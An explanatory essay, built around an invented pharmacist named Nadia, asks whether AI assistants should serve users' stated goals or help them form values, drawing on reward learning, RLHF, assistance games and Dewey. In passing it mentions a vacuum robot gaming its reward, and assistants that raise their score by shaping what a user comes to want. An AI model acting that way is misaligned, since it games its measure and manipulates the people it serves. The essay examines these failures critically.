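# Should AI assistants serve the goals users already have, or support them in forming their values?

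## What the question is and the terms it needs

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person, from answering a question to running a project over many months. Designers usually assume that the user wants something definite, and that the assistant has to find out what it is and bring it about. A rival view, drawn mainly from the American philosopher John Dewey, holds that people work out what they want partly by acting. If that is right, an assistant that does some of the acting also influences what its user comes to want. The two views differ on what an assistant should do when its user starts to change.

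Nadia, an invented user, is a pharmacist. In January she tells her assistant to get her a restaurant of her own within a year. The assistant keeps a long-term memory of their conversations and has access to her email, calendar and bank accounts. It sets up a savings plan, watches for leases and works out with her what each dish would cost to serve. She cooks for her neighbours on Saturdays to try out the menu. Some ask how she does it, and she starts to show them. By June the Saturdays have turned into lessons, and she has begun to care more about teaching people to cook than about opening a restaurant. She has not told the assistant to stop. A landlord has now offered a good site and wants a deposit by Friday.

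One answer is that the assistant should keep working to get Nadia the restaurant. She chose that goal, and she can withdraw it by saying so. Any year-long project includes weeks when something else looks more attractive, and people hand such projects to an assistant partly because it will keep going through those weeks. If the assistant has evidence that she now wants something different, it should ask her and then serve whatever she answers. It should not decide on its own that she has outgrown her instruction. This leaves Nadia in charge of her life, and anyone can judge the assistant's work by whether she got what she wanted. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI had generated, even when the AI's goals were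 just as relevant and better formulated. That is some evidence against an assistant supplying goals of its own, but it leaves open whether Nadia in June still feels that the January goal is hers.

The other answer is that "a restaurant within a year" was Nadia's best guess, made before she had costed a menu or taught anyone anything, and that the Saturdays are how she is finding out what she wants. An assistant that only advances the January goal will pay the deposit and fill her weekends with supplier visits, and by December she will have a lease and no time to teach. On this view, the assistant should also help her form her goals, which here means helping her find out, before a deposit commits her to the restaurant, whether she would stay with teaching. Ji (2026) makes the general argument in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Assistance normally attaches to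 some object, such as a task or a life plan, but many of the largest decisions in a life come up before that object has settled. While it is still forming, Ji argues, progress toward the stated goal is too narrow a measure. The assistance should also be judged by how it affects the person's capacity to understand the future it puts in front of her, to revise it and to make it her own.

Both answers would have the assistant speak to Nadia before Friday, but they differ on the purpose of the conversation. If she already has the relevant wants, the assistant should find out accurately what they are and get back to work. If her wants are still forming, how the assistant asks and what she has had the chance to try beforehand will help determine what she comes to want.

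A chatbot with no memory of past conversations cannot hold Nadia to what she said in January, but current products can. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a memory that ChatGPT builds in the background, designed for hundreds of millions of users and spans of several years. One aim is that a stated preference, such as being vegetarian, should govern what ChatGPT does from then on. OpenAI's example of keeping the memory current is a trip to Singapore that has ended, which is a change in the facts and not in what the traveller cares about. One risk of such personalisation, described in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), is that a system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to the user's past selves and none to her future ones. This risk matters more when an assistant carries out long tasks unsupervised. OpenAI's "dots" are always-on agents, each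 with its own cloud computer and browser. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that they can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keep working while the user is away, though they ask for approval before sensitive actions. On 2 December 2026 the company extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes among their everyday uses helping to start a side business and then looking for leads as it grows, which is close to what Nadia asked for.

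### Ends, preferences, values and rewards

An end is what a person acts for, and a means is whatever she does or uses to achieve it. For Nadia, the lease is a means and the restaurant is the end. But if she wants the restaurant in order to work for herself, it is also a means to independence. Molinaro and colleagues, drawing on a long line of psychology, describe goals as a hierarchy from small tasks to broad aspirations, with links across it. Several routes can lead to the same goal, and a step toward one goal can set back another, as the deposit would use up money and Saturdays that the lessons need. For an assistant, a goal is an end that the user has stated or the assistant has inferred, and that the assistant then works toward.

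A preference is a ranking of one option over another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the mathematics contains only this ordering, which people interpret in different ways: as a disposition to choose one option, as liking it more, or as a judgement that it is better all things considered. For Nadia in June, these interpretations conflict. Given a free Saturday, she picks the lesson over the supplier visit and enjoys it more, but if asked, she would still say that the restaurant is the sounder plan. An assistant that stores "prefers teaching" has stored something true, but whether it should touch the deposit depends on which interpretation is meant.

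A value is something a person cares about and treats as a reason across many choices. Nadia's preference for a restaurant over the pharmacy might come from valuing independence, hospitality, or the craft of cooking. Each would produce the same ranking, but they could lead her to different choices when a new option appears. Suppose a college offers her a salaried job running its teaching kitchen. She will probably refuse if she values independence, but may well accept if she values the craft. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. A system that has learned only a person's rankings is therefore poorly placed to predict which unfamiliar options that person would endorse.

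A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and machine learning uses it to stand for what someone wants. In the usual form it scores the state of the world and the action taken at each step, and the value of a whole course of events is the sum of the scores:

$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\xi$ is the full sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, and $R$ is the reward function. For Nadia, each step might be a week. Spending money would score slightly below zero, the week the restaurant opens would score far above zero, and the assistant would choose the plan with the highest expected total. Designers can write such a function by hand or use reward learning, in which the system infers it from the user's behaviour.

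This form is appealing largely because it is compact, but it leaves things out. Each score depends only on that week's state and action, so a promise Nadia made in March to teach a neighbour's son doesn't affect the scores in August unless the description of August includes it. Scoring outcomes with single numbers also means that, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equal. Nadia may find that a restaurant and a life of teaching are good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they are not equal either, since a slightly lower rent would not decide between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and they describe richer formats that can represent one, such as a list of separate scores instead of a single number.

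As written, $R$ also stays the same over time. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), that assumption may be reasonable within a single session but fails over months of use, because people's higher-level goals shift with their age, personality and circumstances. The paper adds that most methods for training and evaluating language models cannot represent this shift. A designer could add Nadia's current ends to the state $s_t$, but someone would then have to decide how to score a future in which she comes to want to teach, and does, against one in which she still wants a restaurant and gets one.

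### Uncertainty, a change of means and a change of ends

Suppose the assistant's records for June show that Nadia has skipped two calls with suppliers, spent every Saturday with her neighbours and bought six extra chopping boards. Several quite different things could be going on. (One of them, that she is avoiding the hard part of a plan she still believes in, is a lapse and not a change of mind at all.)

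Perhaps Nadia has not changed and the assistant misunderstood her. In that case, she meant "restaurant" as a room where people gather around food, and if anyone had asked in January, she would have said that lessons fitted the description. This is uncertainty about what someone wants, and the assistant needs to correct its estimate. The user can be uncertain too. Molinaro and colleagues describe goals as partly latent, sometimes unknown even to the person pursuing them, and they cite research in which people listing their objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important.

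Or she may want the restaurant as much as ever and have decided that lessons are a cheap way to find regular customers. That is a change of means, because what would count as success is still the same. Giving up on a lease and looking for a food truck is also a change of means, provided a truck still fits her idea of a restaurant.

In the case as described, she has changed her goal. In January she would have called the lessons a distraction, but now a full dining room would disappoint her if nobody there were learning anything.

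Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, make a similar distinction using the example of a user who asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop. She may ask for a brighter image, which changes only the output, or for several rough versions followed by a refinement of the best, which changes the procedure. Or, after seeing the drafts, she may realise that she wants a quiet neighbourhood café, which changes the standard for judging every draft. The length of the exchange does not show which kind of change has happened, because even a single remark can change the standard.

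They write the target at round $t$ as $G_t$. In conventional optimisation it stays at its starting value $G_0$ while the drafts improve. In their model it can move:

$$G_{t+1} = \Phi_G(\mathcal{H}_t)$$

$\mathcal{H}_t$ is the history of the interaction, including the drafts, what each side did and how the user judged the results, and $\Phi_G$ is whatever process turns that history into the next target. The equation makes no prediction, since nobody has specified $\Phi_G$, but it shows that the assistant can influence the next target through the history. Nadia's history contains the menus the assistant chose to cost and the sites it chose to show her, and a different selection might have led her to a different target.

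The boundary between finding out what a user wants and changing it is blurry. Fourati and colleagues call a target *revealed* when the user already had it but could not express it, *refined* when a broad aim becomes specific while keeping its direction, and *constituted* when the interaction forms or replaces the standard itself. If Nadia begins with "good food for local people" and arrives at twelve seats and lunch only, her aim has been refined. It would be odd to say either that she had the twelve seats in mind all along or that she had changed her ends.

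A sceptic can go further and say that every apparent change of ends is really a discovery, so uncertainty is the only problem an assistant ever faces. Fourati and colleagues accept this for some revealed targets but use a thought experiment to resist it elsewhere. In it, a system correctly predicts that the user will end up wanting the neighbourhood café and produces it at once. She may reject it because she has not made the comparisons that would have brought her to like it. Similarly, if an assistant had offered Nadia a teaching kitchen in January, she might have flatly refused, and her refusal would have accurately reflected what she wanted. The sceptic can reply that Nadia was already disposed to fall for teaching. That may be true, but being disposed to acquire an end is different from having it. Otherwise, Nadia would already have every end she could acquire in any life open to her.

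The thought experiment also suggests how to tell the cases apart. If Nadia would have welcomed the lessons in January, given a full description, the assistant was uncertain and has now learned something. If she would drop them tomorrow after learning that they bring in no customers, they are a means. The June records don't show whether either is true, because skipped calls and new chopping boards are consistent with all three cases.

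Each mistake has different consequences. If the assistant takes Nadia's new end for a new means, it will schedule the lessons as publicity and cut them when bookings are slow. If it takes a new means for a new end, she will lose a site she still wants. If it treats a real change as the correction of an earlier misreading, it will still help her teach, but it will have concluded that she never really wanted the restaurant. It will then have no reason to ask why she changed, or whether its own choice of menus and sites was part of the cause.

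## Assistants that serve the goals a user already has

If the assistant simply misread Nadia in January, it needs a better estimate of what she meant, and researchers have worked on that problem for more than 25 years. A goal-satisfaction design treats what the user wants as unknown, estimates it from her choices, ratings or what she writes, and then takes the actions that best satisfy the estimated goals.

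### Learning a reward function from choices

Reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, works in the other direction. It starts with a person's behaviour and searches for the reward function she seems to be maximising. The early algorithms assumed that she acted optimally. Later ones allow for mistakes, usually with a formula called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice $c$ rises with its expected utility:

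$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

$\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when it is zero and almost never makes a mistake when it is very large. Suppose Nadia has chosen the lesson over the supplier visit on nine Saturdays out of ten. With two options, the formula gives the odds of her choosing the lesson as $\exp(\beta\,\Delta U)$, where $\Delta U$ is how much more the lesson is worth to her. The best fit is therefore $\beta\,\Delta U = \ln 9$, about 2.2.

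Nadia's Saturday choices determine only that product. She may strongly prefer teaching to supplier visits but choose carelessly, or slightly prefer teaching and choose very consistently. If $\beta$ can be negative, the same choices even fit a Nadia who prefers supplier visits and reliably picks what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result showing that a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out this absurd reading. The designer therefore has to add assumptions about how people go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a decision Nadia thought about for a week counts for more than one she made in a hurry. Random error is a poor model in any case. If she skips supplier calls because she dreads the telephone, the formula treats each skipped call as evidence that she wants the restaurant less.

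### Training on human ratings

A company training a chatbot for millions of strangers has no such record of each one's behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ratings instead. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022. First, people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Then people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its own answers score well. The scores usually relate to the comparisons through the Boltzmann formula again, this time with two answers as the options:

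$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Researchers disagree about what these comparisons measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF to the economic theory of revealed preference, on which people's choices show what they want, and objects that developers have substituted preferences for values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, in effect, that annotators are judging how good something is as an answer, such as whether it follows the instructions better or is less harmful, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. A reward model trained on such judgements could choose between two draft emails to Nadia's landlord, but it would have learned nothing about whether she should take the lease. The assistant learns her own goals later, from her instructions and its memory.

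Developers no longer use the 2022 recipe as a complete method. By 2024, developers following published recipes such as Tülu 3 trained the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and then rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. With R1, in January 2025, DeepSeek made reinforcement learning on checkable answers the main stage of training. According to Lambert and Timbers, a growing number of developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and then train one general model to match them. Reasoning models trained on checkable answers still go through a great deal of RLHF, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For work that no program can check, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model applies and combines into a score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided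 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubrics most useful where a task calls for partial credit, good explanation or safety. In each of these methods, someone other than the user has usually decided what a good answer is before the user types anything.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in the plan of having a robot watch someone, infer her reward function and adopt it. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the human's reward, whatever it turns out to be. The other flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning treats the human as someone who acts alone while the robot watches. A person who wanted the robot to learn would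 explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try. Their model, now usually called an assistance game, makes both of them players:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, and $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward both players receive when the true parameter is $\theta$. $P_0$ is the joint probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

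At the start, the human sees $\theta$ and the robot doesn't, though both know $P_0$. At each step they see the state, act, receive the same reward and watch what the other did. The robot keeps a belief $b_t$ about $\theta$ and updates it according to how likely the human's action would have been under each possible value:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the human's policy, the rule she uses to choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state and this belief. Because the human and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach and it has a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't need to add either as a separate aim.

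In their example, a human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below one third, and the robot knows this. When it sees two staples, its expected value of $\theta$ becomes one sixth. Ninety staples are then worth 75 in expectation, against 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples.

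The example also shows why she benefits from teaching the robot. Suppose the robot expects her to make whatever she values most at that moment, and $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while if she makes one of each, it will make the mixed batch, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 now but gains her 4.1 later. It gives her the higher total whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

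The robot can become less uncertain about $\theta$, but $\theta$ itself is fixed. The definition calls the parameters "static", and $T$ changes only the state. Suppose the human's $\theta$ moved from 0.1 to 0.9 between her turn and the robot's. The robot would still make 90 staples, which would have been worth 81 to her before the change but only 9 after it. In a longer game, the robot would see her making paperclips and revise its estimate of $\theta$, but it would still assume that $\theta$ had been the same all along. It would pool the old evidence with the new, and might settle on a middle value that she never held. Nadia's assistant would likewise combine five months of restaurant planning with a few weeks of lessons and conclude that she had always been lukewarm about both.

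Later work has made the games much larger but kept this assumption. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about $10^{400}$ possible values of $\theta$, where one value might stand for all the tests a piece of software should pass. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still draws the human's goal once, together with the starting state. If $\theta$ could change, the designer would again face the problem of how to score a future in which Nadia's goals have changed, and would also have to watch for a system that raises its score by influencing that change.

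### The case for serving stated goals

The case for these designs rests on four premises, not on the mathematics. The first is that a user has authority over her own ends. Nadia doesn't owe her assistant a justification for wanting a restaurant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for training models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users in a set order of authority. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative, because it values human autonomy.

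Satisfying a user's expressed preferences is not enough to protect that authority. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects its user from one that wins her agreement by shaping what she wants. An assistant that talked Nadia into a restaurant because restaurants are easy to plan, and then delivered one, would score perfectly on such a measure. A defender can add a rule that the assistant supplies facts and plans, and only the user revises her ends. The forum post *On The Formal Definition of Alignment* proposes this, and adds that in any discussion of values each side should be about equally likely to change the other's mind. The rule fits the idea of authority well, but it has to come from outside the reward function, and it assumes that an assistant can choose which facts to mention without affecting what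 the user goes on to want.

A stated goal also gives everyone something to check. Nadia can tell whether she has a restaurant by next January without trusting the assistant's account of itself. But what people can check is often slightly different from what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt, whose best strategy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes a related point about current training, that being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much. An assistant could meet Nadia's deadline with a restaurant that closes by March. Defenders can fairly answer that she would notice and could restate the goal. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an assistant has helped her develop well, and a company could claim success at that whatever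 happened to her. This seems to me the strongest of the four premises, though it supports keeping a checkable goal more than keeping the same goal.

Defenders also argue that an assistant with no view on how its user should develop cannot be paternalistic, because paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good, and such an assistant has no idea of what is good for her. Yet an assistant on a long project has to fill gaps in its instructions, and its choices can influence the user whether or not it has views. Even a follow-up question can influence her. According to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), it may help a user state a preference she already has or discover one that is only partly formed.

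Not all leading companies want an assistant without views, either. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its models, asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, her final goals and the unstated standards she would expect an answer to meet. It also asks Claude to respect her right to decide matters within her own life, and to give weight to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If a model can do all of this, it can have views and still avoid paternalism. A defender of assistants without views can still say that having none is the surest protection, since a model that cares about a user's flourishing may misjudge it. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns deliberate interference, and an assistant can change Nadia's ends without intending to.

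The remaining premise is that users know what they want from most tasks, such as getting a train ticket or correcting a spreadsheet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that people often start writing or design tasks before they know what they want. In their example, a user asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" and finds out which tone she means only after rejecting one draft as too intimate and the next as too distant.

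The researchers trained two small models on conversations with simulated users. For each simulated user, a language model listed the requirements that a finished story, article or drawing met, and arranged them in a tree from vague to specific. The user started with a few vague requirements and could ask only for those already discovered. The assistant earned a point for each new requirement it helped the user discover and lost points for long answers. The trained models uncovered about 10% more requirements than the best alternatives, in conversations about a third shorter. The simulator's rules favored assistants that offered concrete options over those that asked broad questions, so a study with 75 real people is stronger evidence. They finished writing tasks faster with the trained model and were more satisfied.

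The defender can also reply that every tree in the experiment was complete before the conversation began, so the assistant was still serving a fixed goal, though one the user couldn't yet see. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how users discover intents, not how they construct them, and that they leave out users who abandon an intent. Goal satisfaction can therefore cover many unsettled tasks if the assistant is patient and shows drafts, but it doesn't cover Nadia's, because she is abandoning an intent. "Most" also refers to the number of tasks, not their importance, and a thousand train tickets may matter less to her life than one lease.

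### Informed preferences and extrapolated volition

Suppose the assistant knows that the drains at the site Nadia has been offered cannot handle a commercial kitchen, but Nadia does not. Serving her actual preference would mean paying the deposit. The usual solution is to serve her informed preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several versions of this. In one, her underlying preferences are fixed but she is still learning what they are, which relaxes the assistance game's assumption that the human knows $\theta$. In another, the system corrects for her false beliefs. The most ambitious version also estimates what she would want if she thought harder about what she values.

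For the drains this works, and the assistant need only tell her. For harder cases the repair weakens the premise about authority. Nadia can say what she wants now, but what a better-informed Nadia would want is a prediction, and her own disagreement no longer settles whether it is right. An assistant could override her in the name of a person she has never been. (Dewey would object further that until she has acted, there may be no informed end to predict.)

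Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004, extends the idea to all of humanity. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer, and would act where those wishes agree. *On The Formal Definition of Alignment* rejects this because the AI could override people's present values with predicted ones, and because it is doubtful that everyone's values would converge. A commenter replied that the paper's own scheme ends up much like Yudkowsky's. It lets an AI override people whose values are extremely dangerous, so it too needs advisers that look ahead and limits on what people may do to one another. Even a scheme built on user control seems to need some judgement about which values to protect.

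Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that informed preferences can account for learning but not for a change of values. If Nadia gives up the site because of the drains, her new preference is better informed than her old one, and the assistant has a reason to follow it. But people also change by drifting, by adapting to what is available, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by going through something that transforms them, and their later preferences need not be better informed. Even if Nadia in January and Nadia in June both knew every relevant fact about restaurants and teaching, they might still disagree, and an assistant meant to serve her informed preferences would have two conflicting sets to follow.

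A fully informed January Nadia would also know that she was going to fall for teaching, but knowing this wouldn't settle how she felt about it. She might look forward to the change, or she might see it as losing her nerve and ask the assistant to help her resist it. The criticism therefore seems right to me, though the repair still works for the many changes that do come from learning a fact.

### Norms for the role of an assistant

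Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning an AI system with standards appropriate to its role. The assistant still learns about the user's preferences, but they no longer define good assistance. People already judge doctors and accountants this way. A good accountant works for her client's aims, but the standards of her job also determine what she must disclose and what she won't do.

They suggest standards such as these for a general-purpose assistant. It should not assume it knows for certain what the user wants, or apply a preference from one part of her life to another without good reason. When options are hard to compare, it should help her make as informed a choice as possible and not pretend to know which is best. It should understand the values behind her requests and let them develop through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting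 them. It should also respect other people, and may refuse to help the user harm them. With the deposit due on Friday, such an assistant would explain to Nadia how the lease would affect her Saturdays, but would not choose between the restaurant and the lessons for her.

They argue that this departs less from current practice than it seems to, because RLHF annotators already judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Company documents have since taken a similar approach. OpenAI writes that its models should work to understand users' goals, give critical feedback, and help users make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda. *Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences to better support people's relationships and institutions.

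Under the proposal, an assistant should allow acceptable changes of value and avoid causing unacceptable ones, but the proposal doesn't specify how to tell them apart. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that this isn't obvious, and they would leave the standards to agreement among the people affected. Until such an agreement exists, the company that trains the assistant sets the standards. Unlike a fixed reward parameter, though, role norms can still cover how Nadia's values change as well as how well her current ones are served.

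### Whether models infer values or surface preferences

An assistant has to infer the values behind a request, often from choices that several values would explain. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this. They showed a model a series of choices by one user in which a value always came paired with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. They then switched the pairings and asked the model to predict whether the same user would pick an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. A model that followed the user's value rather than the writing style would predict the informal tool.

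The study used 11 values from moral philosophy and psychology, and 20 superficial preferences chosen using crowdworkers' ratings. Each of nine models answered 12,000 test questions after seeing 5, 20 or 40 example choices. The models followed the value 30% of the time on average, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

| Condition | Share of predictions that followed the value |
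|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| Average of nine models | 0.30 |
| Told to generalise from the value | 0.33 |
| Told to reason step by step | 0.25 |
| User's preferred value was tradition | 0.51 |
| User's preferred value was universalism | 0.42 |

More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Suppose the cooks explain the food at every café Nadia praised, and each café also happened to have a handwritten menu. An assistant with this tendency would look for handwritten menus.

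The 0.30 score has several limitations. In the examples, the value and the style predicted the user's choices equally well, so a model that followed the style was consistent with everything it had been shown. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with Nadia's Saturdays, where one record of choices fits several explanations. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case, because values and surface features only partly overlap in ordinary life. The study also has no comparable human score. Human participants predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. Language models were also highly accurate when told which values the options embodied, which suggests that they had trouble inferring the value from the choices. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the score is a poor guide to the assistants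 people use at the end of 2026.

An assistant can avoid the problem by starting from a description of the user's values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) represents each user by her priorities among 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, identifies which of them a question involves, and adjusts the answer to match. Its stated aim is for answers to reflect the user's priorities, whether or not they predict what she would choose. If Nadia's profile had ranked helping others above independence, her assistant might have mentioned teaching in February. But a profile records a person's values at one time, and if she filled it in when she asked for the restaurant, it would describe her as she was in January.

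## Dewey's account of how ends form in action

On John Dewey's account, Nadia would make a profile of her values out of date by acting on it. As a pragmatist, Dewey (1859–1952) tested ideas by what follows from acting on them, and he treated the judgement that something is good as a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* sums up the simplest such judgement as "try it, you'll like it". "A restaurant within a year" is then Nadia's hypothesis about how to live, and the Saturdays are part of the evidence. Dewey set out the theory in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) and the shorter *Theory of Valuation* (1939). Recent AI papers that cite him include *Constructive Alignment*.

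### From habit to a new end

In Dewey's account, activity comes before desire. A hungry newborn cries without knowing what crying will bring, and someone feeds it. Once the baby connects the two, it cries in order to be fed, and this is the first time it acts on a desire. The desires it acquires later depend partly on which of its cries the adults answer.

Adults do most things out of habit, which requires no desire at the time. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey’s moral philosophy*, gives the example of a parent who always puts her daughter to bed at eight. Believing that it is eight o'clock is enough for the parent to start the routine.

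Habits stop working when circumstances change or when two of them conflict. The person first feels this as unease and has to work out what is wrong. Dewey calls this a problematic situation. He thinks people revise their description of the problem as well as their solutions, as a doctor may reconsider a diagnosis when the treatment fails. Friday's deposit puts Nadia in such a situation because she can't keep both the restaurant plan and the lessons going. She could describe her problem as a shortage of time, a loss of nerve or a mistaken plan, and each description suggests a different remedy.

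She then deliberates, which *Human Nature and Conduct* describes as a "dramatic rehearsal" in which a person tries out each competing habit or impulse in imagination. Nadia pictures signing the lease, getting through the first winter and telling her neighbours that the lessons are over, and she notices what attracts her and what she dreads. She can still back out, because she has only imagined signing. Dewey thinks people deliberate because they have too many preferences, and that they choose when the competing preferences give way to a single one that lets them act again. They choose badly if one impulse grows until it crowds out the rest, and well if they find a course that gives each impulse some place in an altered form. Nadia would be choosing badly if she signed because the dining room is beautiful. She might be choosing well if she opened a small restaurant that closes on Saturdays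 for lessons.

She settles on an end-in-view, a foreseen result that she holds provisionally and uses to guide what she does now. Welchman's example is a mariner who sees a storm ahead and decides to make for port. The port is his end for the moment, but it is also a means of continuing the voyage, which is itself a means to something else. Because ports are also means, he can compare them. The safest would delay him and incur penalties, another offers less shelter but a shorter delay, and his home port would also incur penalties but would let the crew see their families. If he has time, he may ask what his ranking reveals about his character, and whether he likes it. Dewey calls such ends "turning points in activity", since a ship that reaches port will sail again.

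Finally the person acts, and compares what happens with what she expected. If she values the results less than she thought she would, she revises the end. The revised end guides what she does next, and if it keeps working it becomes a habit she no longer has to think about.

### Valuing and evaluating

Dewey separates two meanings of "value". To value something, or prize it, is to like it, hold on to it or move towards it, and this can happen without thought. To evaluate it, or appraise it, is to judge whether it is worth valuing, given what it takes to get and what it leads to. Dewey compares the distinction to the difference between eating something and finding out whether it is nourishing. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream has valued it without judging it. If she says "I like ice cream", she is only reporting that she values it.

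The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy continues with an adult who finds that ice cream gives her a stomach ache because she cannot digest lactose. She considers giving it up, taking pills, or buying a lactose-free kind. She now chooses the lactose-free kind, because it tastes just as good and the pills are a nuisance. Her appraisal has changed what she values, because she now wants something different and knows why. Dewey calls the result of repeating this process taste, or "liking for a reason". A novice and a connoisseur may like the same thing, but the connoisseur can say what is good about it and has enough experience to be fairly confident that nothing she learns later will put her off.

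Prizing and appraising can also conflict. As Welchman points out, a person may prize something that works badly, or despise something that does its job perfectly. Nadia clearly prizes the lessons, but she has not yet appraised teaching as a way to earn a living, which would mean asking about fees, insurance and whether she would still enjoy it on a rainy weekday. A system that infers her reward function from what she does on Saturdays treats that behaviour as showing how much teaching is worth to her, whereas Dewey would treat it as material for a judgement she still has to make.

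### The ditch and the suit

A woman is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. At first she thinks only that she needs to jump across or build a bridge. Each idea leads her to look for facts, such as how wide the ditch is and whether there is a log nearby. If all goes well, she ends with a single description of both the problem and its solution: drag this log to the narrowest part and walk across. But she may find that the only log long enough is thin at one end. Her balance is poor, a fall would injure her badly, and the lake no longer seems so attractive. Or she may notice a hungry-looking bear on the far side, and then the problem is what would happen after she crossed.

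Dewey concludes that reaching the lake was only provisionally her end, and that by studying the means she was also learning what the end was worth. A designer of a goal-satisfaction system can accept the story without accepting this conclusion. Suppose she values reaching the lake at 10 and expects the downsides of the walk to amount to 2. The log raises her estimate of the downsides to 15, so she turns back. She still values the lake at 10 and has changed only that estimate. A reward function can represent all of this, provided it scores injuries as well as reaching the lake. The ditch example is therefore a good argument against an assistant whose only instruction is to get her to the lake, but it doesn't show that deliberation ever changes what a person cares about.

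Dewey's other example comes closer to showing that. A man is shopping for a suit, and he usually cares more about price and durability than about style. If deliberation consisted of applying those priorities, he could score each suit on its durability $D$, cheapness $C$ and style $S$, and buy the one with the highest total:

$$V = w_D D + w_C C + w_S S$$

The weights $w_D$, $w_C$ and $w_S$ would be fixed before he entered the shop. But he needs the suit to interview for a job that would pay far more than he earns now. He may decide that style matters more than price this time, because he has to make a good impression. Or he may expect to care more about style once he can afford to, and buy the expensive suit now so that he will still like it then. Or he may decide that durability hardly matters, because he expects to wear the suit only until he gets the job, and thinks his tastes will then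 change in ways he can't predict. According to Dewey, the price and the cut are facts about the suit, but the man is still deciding how much they should count.

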